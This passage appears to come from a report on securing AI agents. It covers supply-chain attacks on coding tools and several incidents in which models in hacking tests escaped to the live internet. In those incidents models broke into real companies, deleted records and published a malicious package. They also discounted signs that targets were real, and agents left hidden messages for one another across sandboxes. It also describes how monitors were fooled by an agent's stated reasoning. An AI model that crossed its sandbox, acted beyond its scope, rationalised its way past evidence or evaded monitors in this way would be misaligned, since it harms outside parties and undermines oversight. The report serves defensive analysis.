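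The intrusion also exposed some archived source code and customer support data, along with traces from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Cursor says its own monitoring detected the intrusion. The company cut off Fireworks, replaced all the credentials used in its internal systems and rebuilt the marketplace. It also restricted where many credentials can be used from and began scanning more of its stored data for secrets.

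### Which controls failed and which were in the path

| Case | Where the attacker got in | Earlier-stage control that failed or was missing | Runtime control in the path | Did it limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Development | Narrow permissions for the build token; review before release | None that the code reached | No, a coding error prevented the harm |
| Nx | Development | Safe build workflow; provenance check at installation | Agents' folder limits, prompts and refusals | A little, but a script stole most secrets directly |
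| postmark-mcp | Release of an update | Check on the publisher; review of the update | None reported | No |
| Cline | Development | Prompt response to a warning; replacement of the exposed token | Bug-sorting agent's read-only access to code | It protected the source code but not the token |
| Cursor | A supplier, then the marketplace | Removal of credentials from stored traces; check on the cached extension | Lack of administrator rights on users' machines | Yes, it helped block remote login on most machines |

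The maintainers identified some of the missing controls themselves. Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone with access to the Nx repository could also publish to npm, and Cline admits to deleting the wrong token. The check on Cursor's cached extension is inferred from Cursor's finding that Open VSX, the marketplace's source, never held the malicious version. Comparing the cached copy with the one on Open VSX should have revealed the difference.

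Every row includes an earlier-stage failure because these are all supply-chain attacks, so we can't use the table to judge whether such failures cause more harm than weak sandboxes do. The table does show that a runtime control on the agent is often in the wrong place to stop an attack on a component. The Nx install script and the tampered Cursor extension both ran outside the agent, where only limits on the whole computer or build system could have contained them.

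### Where restricted access reduced the harm

Stolen credentials played a part in at least four of the five attacks. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites the security company Rubrik's finding that credential theft was the main aim in about half of software supply-chain incidents. If so, an attack should do less damage where attackers find fewer useful keys.

The Cline case supports this. The plugin for JetBrains editors had its own repository and publishing credentials, which the attack never exposed. The tokens for the other editor extensions were vulnerable at first, but Cline replaced them properly on 9 February. Nobody published an unauthorised version of the plugin or the other extensions. Cursor's main application, which ships from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never reached, was not tampered with either.

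The Nx malware published secrets only if the computer had GitHub's command-line tool and the attacker could use it to create a repository. Wiz thinks other users may have run the malware and had their secrets collected in a file that never left the machine. A computer without an active GitHub login could therefore be compromised in the same way with much less harm. Network restrictions might not have helped the users whose secrets were published, because the data went to GitHub, which a developer's egress rules would normally allow. In the Cursor attack, the data went to the attacker's own server, so an egress rule covering the editor could have blocked it. Both points about egress are inferences, since neither Wiz nor Cursor tested such a rule.

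Fireworks' customers offer a rougher comparison. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions at the company that month. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares three customers affected:

- At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and Uber's alerts never went off.
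- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), most had no label identifying the writer or workspace, and none included the results of tool calls. Notion says the attacker did not breach its own systems.
- Cursor lost traces containing live credentials, which led to the attack on its marketplace.

David, a security engineer, infers that companies should send suppliers as little data as possible and restrict each key to the networks where the supplier needs it. The comparison fits that advice but doesn't prove it. The attacker may have put more effort into Cursor, and Notion still told affected customers to replace any passwords they had typed into a chat.

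Most of these limits came from decisions people made before the attack, such as giving a plugin its own credentials or not giving an editor administrator rights.

### Signed releases are not enough

Both Nx and Cline adopted trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release only from a particular build process, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This would have blocked the unauthorised Cline release, assuming the attacker had only the old token. It offers less protection if the attacker controls the build process, as happened at Nx, and the malicious package could then carry a valid provenance record.

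In October 2026, attackers compromised the tensorlake package on npm (Socket, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack*, 2026). Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) reports that the malware searched for Claude settings and cloud credentials, and spread by producing valid provenance records. The malware could also delete the user's files if someone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens before cleaning the machine, which made the usual emergency response dangerous.

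*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads. Nx's additional requirement that a person approve each release would still help in such cases, if that person checks what is being released.

### What published cases leave out

The public record includes only attacks that someone noticed. If the developer of postmark-mcp had copied only one email in a hundred, the theft might have gone on for much longer. Dramatic cases also get more coverage, which may explain why a failed attempt to wipe computers through Amazon Q is better known than many successful thefts of passwords.

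An attack that a sandbox stops usually harms no one and goes unreported. One exception came in October 2026, when the security company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer with instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. The company's product blocked the package. When its researchers recreated the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program named in the file more than 90% of the time. Forever Security had a commercial reason to publish this success, but a company whose ordinary sandbox stops an attack has much less reason to announce it, so published cases probably understate how often runtime controls prevent harm.

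Early reports of an incident can also be wrong. AWS initially wrote that someone had "attempted" to change the Amazon Q extension, and only later confirmed that the changed code had reached users. Early reports on the Cursor attack traced the tampered extension to Anthropic's official publishing account, but two weeks later Cursor reported that the attacker had placed it directly in the cache. Someone relying on the early reports might have recommended stronger protection for publisher accounts, which would not have stopped this attack.

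As in the registry scans, download counts are a poor guide to harm here. Nx normally has six million installs a week, or about 143,000 every four hours, but Wiz identified around 1,700 users whose secrets were published. Many installs would have fetched an older version, and one automated build system can install the same package many times a day. The 1,700 excludes anyone whose secrets the malware collected but did not publish, so the number of computers that ran it is still unknown.

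## Incidents in which agents left their test environments

A developer that hires an outside firm to test its models depends on that firm's software. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each confirmed that a model had attacked a real organisation's systems during a test run by the same firm, Irregular. The tests measured how well the models could hack, typically by having them break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. The test network was connected to the internet when it should have been isolated.

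### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began looking for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents that the company found among 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth, a January incident that its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

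Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where the model could search.

| Model | What else went wrong in the test | What happened outside it | How the model interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It treated the machine as part of the exercise |
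| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | It downloaded the company's user data and deleted records | It recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours, before the model had finished | It broke into one outside system and downloaded files | It decided the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
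| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional document referred to software on a real public repository | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed | It explained away signs that the internet was real |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a package on PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these systems still leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

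Nobody stopped the attacks while they were happening, although each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not detected the attacks either.

Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about one in 23,500, led to an attack. The rate among runs with an open connection is probably higher, because the total includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access.

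### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these incidents, quotes CNN's report that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. According to Fortune (2026), Meta promised a full retrospective. IBM reports that Irregular said the case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

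Google's case happened earlier but became public later. In May, Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during one of Irregular's tests. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not need to tell the public. Google confirmed the attacks in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had not disclosed them because the models had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion when they discovered that the target was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Google informed the three companies and changed its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity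 Test* (2026).

Stopping at that point is better than continuing, as Opus 4.7 did, but by then the model has already broken in. Google's silence also shows that the public record depends on what developers choose to disclose.

OpenAI reported that in one of Irregular's tests, its model attacked a real website whose domain name matched the fictional target's. The same kind of coincidence had led Opus 4.7 into a real company's system, where it found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Several developers may therefore have sent models into the same flawed exercise. Using models from four developers did not protect against a mistake in the environment they shared.

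### The case for stronger containment

One explanation is that the environment failed and the models did what they were instructed to do in the exercise. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July, when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, also treated the incidents mainly as a containment problem. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter about Meta's case that blamed the industry's testing norms and called such misconfigurations unacceptable.

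Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost true by definition, since a model without internet access can't attack anyone over the internet. In August, the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

How containment should be strengthened depends on how the agent got out. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's July incident, in which an agent found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. Irregular's environments needed a check that every route to the internet was closed. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, so it needed a stronger sandbox and a search for unknown flaws.

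The open connection was a runtime control failure, but the mistake that caused it came earlier. Anthropic thinks validating every internet route before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The case for better tests and training

In UK AISI's July test, mentioned earlier, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Willison quotes the institute as finding 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. The agents' attacks on real people and organisations failed. Because the agents did not break through any boundary, the fault lay in how the institute set up the tests, how the models behaved, or both.

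Anthropic changed its view of its three July incidents after studying them more closely. In July it had largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that the models had been reckless.

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model that appears to have been able to recognise the signs of a real system but discounted them while pursuing its goal. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

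Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with changes. In one set of replays, it added stronger signs that the system was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

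Other replays point to simple ways to improve the tests. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. This fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information. It never acted against the company when the operator prohibited access. The internal research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target if Anthropic had offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty.

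Reminders about scope lose their effect quickly. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. If the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A single sentence about scope at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. However, these replays began partway through an attack, and a model that is already attacking may be harder to stop than one given clear limits from the start.

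Training probably contributed too. Anthropic had considered releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained on some impossible tasks, with rewards for accepting failure. It released a version without that training, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now regards the decision as a mistake. In simulated hacking exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

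Those percentages don't estimate behaviour in real use, because the simulation software was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that decided they were in a simulation were right. But the two newer models still caused severe harm in nearly a third of runs, so even with training this effective, containment would still be needed to prevent a lot of harm. For Irregular's tests, closing the connection was a more reliable remedy than better training. Better training matters most where the model has a legitimate connection, as at UK AISI, or finds a flaw that nobody knew about.

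### Tests need their own runtime controls

Testing comes earlier in the lifecycle than runtime controls, but a model being tested is already operating as an agent, and it may have fewer safeguards than the version customers receive. Developers switch off classifiers that block hacking so they can measure how well the model hacks.

Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three near the beginning because the task itself was to hack a computer, so they would also have stopped a properly isolated test. Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones, would have caught two of the three. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal exercise.

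A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 1% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The reasoning included claims that the internet was simulated, which the monitor also treated as true. Giving a monitor the agent's own justification can therefore make it less effective.

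Anthropic responded by building controls for tests. It paused outside groups' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can allow a model to hack its assigned target while protecting everything else.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules before and during each test:

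- Before a test, they check that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- In the prompt, they state which targets and actions the model may use.
- During the test, they monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

Under the rules, testers should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access is false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it finds is simulated.

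Anthropic has resumed outside tests under these rules. It also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's next serious failure happened during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted environment through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The agent ran for two and a half hours after reaching the internet, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

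OpenAI had already tightened its rules in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a requirement to halt a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September agent ran five times that long. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed, which suggests at least part of the delay came from trouble stopping the agent after someone noticed it.

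During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

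OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's account of an earlier incident in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and changed what the recipients did.

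OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups the resulting measures by stage. The table's last column distinguishes earlier-stage controls from runtime controls.

| Stage | OpenAI's measure | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before advanced training continues | Safety case | Earlier-stage |
| Training and research tests | No live internet access | Runtime |
| Training and research tests | Continual attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models | Earlier-stage test of a runtime control |
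| Training and research tests | Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet, and a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of an order | Runtime |
| Before staff use a model | Review, including alignment tests | Earlier-stage |
| During staff use | Close monitoring of behaviour | Runtime |
| Before public release | Further review | Earlier-stage |
| During public use | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Runtime |

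The 35-second limit would make a large difference if someone gave the order promptly. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its incident. If its run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, as Anthropic's runs did, it averaged about one to three actions a minute. At that pace, an agent would take one or two actions in 35 seconds and roughly 140 to 470 in two and a half hours.

But the 35-second limit starts only when someone orders the halt. If monitoring takes an hour to notice the escape, more than an hour passes before the agent stops. Halting the model also doesn't undo what it has done. A malicious package, for example, would stay on a public repository until someone removed it. The offline environment and the automatic stop therefore probably help more than the 35-second limit does on its own.

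OpenAI's programme relies heavily on runtime controls during training, and the company has to keep testing them as its models become better at finding weaknesses.

### What carries over to business agents

These cases show that a laboratory test can harm people who have nothing to do with it, and that a developer can test a model extensively without discovering how it will behave in an unusual situation. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed real and simulated elements and lacked a permitted solution.

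A business can't use these incidents to estimate how often its own agents will break into other companies. IBM notes that researchers gave the models offensive goals and reduced their normal safeguards. An agent that processes invoices has no instruction to attack anything and, if it uses a released model, normally has those safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and OpenAI also distinguishes its research environments from the settings where customers use its models. Many of the incidents also involved an impossible task or a run of many hours, and a business can avoid or limit both.

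Even so, agents can exceed their limits on tasks that don't involve hacking. Willison describes OpenAI agents that discovered they could edit public wikis while working on a web research benchmark. They exchanged thousands of messages there over weeks to help one another. Anthropic also simulated ordinary software and data work that the agent could finish only by probing or crossing its sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The improvement is consistent with Mythos 5.2's results in the sandbox tests described earlier, but a business can't assume that every model it uses has improved as much.

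The practical lessons for a business are to check that a sandbox blocks what it is supposed to block, tell the agent which systems it may touch, and give it a way to report that a task is impossible. Operators usually connect business agents to real systems on purpose, so these agents can also do harm within their granted permissions, without escaping.

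## How deployed agents are protected in practice

A company choosing an agent usually has to rely on what the developer publishes about the agent's security. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects this information for 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve work mainly through chat, five control a browser or a device, and 13 automate business tasks. The Index leaves out specialised agents, including those that only write code, and agents available only to a company's own staff.

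The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from websites, documentation, demonstrations and emails with developers. They did not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition, so these figures don't reflect changes developers made in 2026.

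| What the public information describes | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---:|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools (consumer agents) | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection (consumer agents) | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
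| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing come from Anthropic and OpenAI. This count depends on what qualifies as testing. An outside firm also tried to break into HubSpot's agent builder, but it is not counted here because HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

### Missing documents and missing controls

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent, so the table doesn't show how many agents lack a control. Nine agents have a documented sandbox, but the number that actually have one could be much higher. Business platforms often run agents on their own servers, and some probably isolate them without describing how.

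The number of agents that run in a sandbox could also be lower than nine, because an agent can have a sandbox that is turned off. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, yet its shell sandbox is off by default. Buyers still need to check whether an agent's sandbox is on and what it covers.

Information was missing from 66% of the safety entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe optional safeguards customers can set up, but no sandbox. This leaves much of the security work to customers, who can't inspect the underlying model. The platform's developer can't foresee every way customers will use the platform.

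Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had particularly little documentation for such an autonomous product. Once it started a task, users could not easily intervene until it finished. The researchers found no documented sandbox, third-party test or safety evaluation specific to the agent, although security researchers had reported several ways to hijack it through prompt injection. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, so the lack of test results doesn't mean the company ignored the problem.

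In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a widening gap between the pace of deployment and safety evaluation. The Index is good evidence of a gap in what developers publish, but weaker evidence of a gap in testing, since a developer may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private. The table also can't show whether developers put more work into runtime controls than into testing, because mentioning a sandbox discloses less than publishing test results.

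### How people supervise Claude Code

Developers' documents also don't show whether people use the controls they are given. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action but offers full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%.

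Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check actions in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. On this view, people supervise at a different point as they gain experience, rather than supervising less.

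The explanation is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting have little to do with security. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include suspicion of an attack, though the list is not exhaustive. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

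The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. An occasional user who turns it on may not watch the agent as closely.

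Even an attentive user may interrupt too late, because the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds and a hijacked agent can send out a password with a single command. Long turns are hard to watch from start to finish, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Interruptions are therefore better suited to stopping an agent that is slowly going off course than to stopping a quick theft.

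#### When Claude stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns, and it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. Across a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included requesting missing passwords or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

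These questions offer little protection against an attack, because a model that mistakes an attacker's instruction for the user's may not stop to ask. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

#### Agents that other companies build

Anthropic also studied 998,481 tool calls, or requests to use a tool, made through its public interface for developers. These came from thousands of customers, many of whom had built their own agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

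People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. They are therefore less often involved in the work where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

These percentages are rough. Claude itself classified the calls, and in checks by Anthropic's researchers it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It may also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work in a separate system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. The sample counts calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times a day affects the results far more than one that makes a single large payment.

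Irreversible actions make up only 0.8% of this sample, but there were still about 8,000 of them. The overall figures don't show how many of these had a safeguard, which matters more for security than the average across all calls.

### Approval fatigue

Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests may start approving new ones without reading them. Anthropic noticed this problem, called approval fatigue, within weeks of launching Claude Code. It makes approval prompts less protective, even though the agent still asks every time and the user can still refuse.

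The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier doesn't measure how serious approval fatigue is. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous, and refuse about 700. The approval rate is about 93% whether they refuse all five dangerous requests or none. To measure fatigue, a developer would have to insert test requests that a careful person should refuse but that do no harm if approved, then check whether people refuse them less often as the number of prompts grows.

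One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Most commands need approval without the sandbox, but with it, commands that stay within the permitted folders and network addresses run immediately, and Claude Code notifies the user only when a command tries to go beyond them.

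Anthropic's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, but fewer prompts do not necessarily mean fewer compromises. Approving every action automatically would remove all the prompts without adding any protection. The sandbox does block some harmful actions, though the 84% figure doesn't measure how many. People may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, which would improve security, but Anthropic did not report whether they do. The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may set up a sandbox better than most customers would.

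When Anthropic launched the feature, it wrote that the sandbox would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection. Its documentation is more cautious, and the leaks through approved addresses described earlier justify that caution.

Another remedy is to let software answer the permission prompts, as Claude Code's auto mode does. According to Anthropic, it catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it happens. Fatigue doesn't affect this kind of check, but it would still miss about one such action in six, so it works best with a sandbox as a backup.

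### Agents inside organisations

Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The figure does not show which controls the companies had at each stage of adoption.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers a report that associates sandboxing with about 2.6 times less residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place. Isolation in a container or the cloud is associated with about six times less. These are reductions of about 62% and 83%, so the report concludes that most of the benefit comes from the first step, sandboxing. It recommends that buyers insist on a sandbox that the supplier has documented and tested.

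These figures come from scoring agents, not from counting prevented attacks. If having a sandbox raises an agent's score, sandboxed agents will appear safer partly by definition. Agents with better isolation may also come from suppliers who are more careful in other ways.

Operators may benefit more from the report's finding that the same platform could score very differently depending on whether assessors looked at the version the supplier shipped or the one a customer had set up. These differences were larger than those between whole classes of agent. A purchasing team may therefore approve one configuration while the security team ends up responsible for another. A review before purchase is then not enough, because someone also has to check the agent as installed and again when its settings change. The same problem makes a survey answer such as "we use sandboxing" hard to interpret unless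 respondents also say which tools the sandbox covers and whether anyone has tested it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Developers run agents inside their own companies too, often with access to valuable code and computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be severely misaligned or to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. These include sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, automated monitoring of completed actions and reviews of proposed code changes.

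Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the independent evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

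If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk could rise with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are now. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would limit catastrophic harm if a model had a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere.

METR judged how much the safeguards contribute to confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. A monitor could be too weak for that purpose and still catch many ordinary mistakes, so the review doesn't show that the safeguards are useless. The review also doesn't cover how well a customer's sandbox resists a malicious skill or a hostile email.

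The evidence behind the review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore have some reason to discount a developer's published account of its own monitoring, at least until someone independent has tested it.

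Evaluators can get better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Since commissioning the August review, Anthropic has also announced closer access for evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to take place on different terms.

### The missing incident rates

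None of this evidence shows how often comparable agents suffer serious incidents with and without a particular control. An operator choosing between a better sandbox and stricter component review would need that comparison for both. Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that the field has no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving.

An unprotected agent may have avoided trouble only because nobody has tried to attack it, so a low number of reported incidents would not show that agents are well protected. In the same comment, Anthropic wrote that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. Incidents involving unprotected agents could increase quickly as agents gain access to more valuable data.

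Simply comparing companies could also mislead. A company that sandboxes its agents may also review their components carefully, and the comparison would attribute the benefits of both to the sandbox. Or a company may use its strongest sandbox for its most dangerous agents, which would make the sandbox look less effective than it is. Monitoring can also distort the comparison because it helps operators notice compromises. If two groups of agents each suffer ten compromises, and operators notice eight in the monitored group but only two in the other, monitoring would seem to quadruple the number of compromises.

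Serious incidents may also be too rare for one operator to study. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a serious incident each year, and a sandbox halves that rate. An operator comparing 10,000 agents with a sandbox to 10,000 without would expect five incidents in the first group and ten in the second over a year, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 100,000 agents in each group, the expected numbers would be 50 and 100, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

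Large developers have enough users to attempt such a study. For example, a developer could turn the sandbox on by default for a randomly chosen half of new users and leave it optional for the rest. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in other ways, including how carefully they choose skills. The developer would still have to find out about harm on users' own computers, perhaps by asking both groups the same questions about stolen passwords, deleted files and unwanted messages.

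## What experts and governments recommend

Companies and governments have to rely largely on expert judgement because they lack incident rates for comparing one control with another. A recommendation is evidence only of what informed people believe will work, even when dozens of organisations agree, because they may all have read the same research and tested nothing themselves.

### NIST's request and the replies

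On 8 January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked developers, operators and security researchers how to secure agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems. It focused on three risks that come from the model, rather than on flaws that agents share with other software. These risks are hostile data that misleads the model during training or use, backdoors planted in it, and harmful behaviour by a model nobody has tampered with.

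NIST's questions probably influenced the answers. One of the five topics was entirely about limiting, modifying and monitoring the environments where agents act, while supply-chain security appeared by name in only one sub-question. NIST also listed nine priority questions for respondents with little time. Three of these concerned the agent's environment, but the list left out the questions about how to update agents safely and what documentation model developers should pass on.

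Wallsten and Oh Lam's 80 or so substantive comments are a small share of the more than 930 that Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST staff published their own summary in May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

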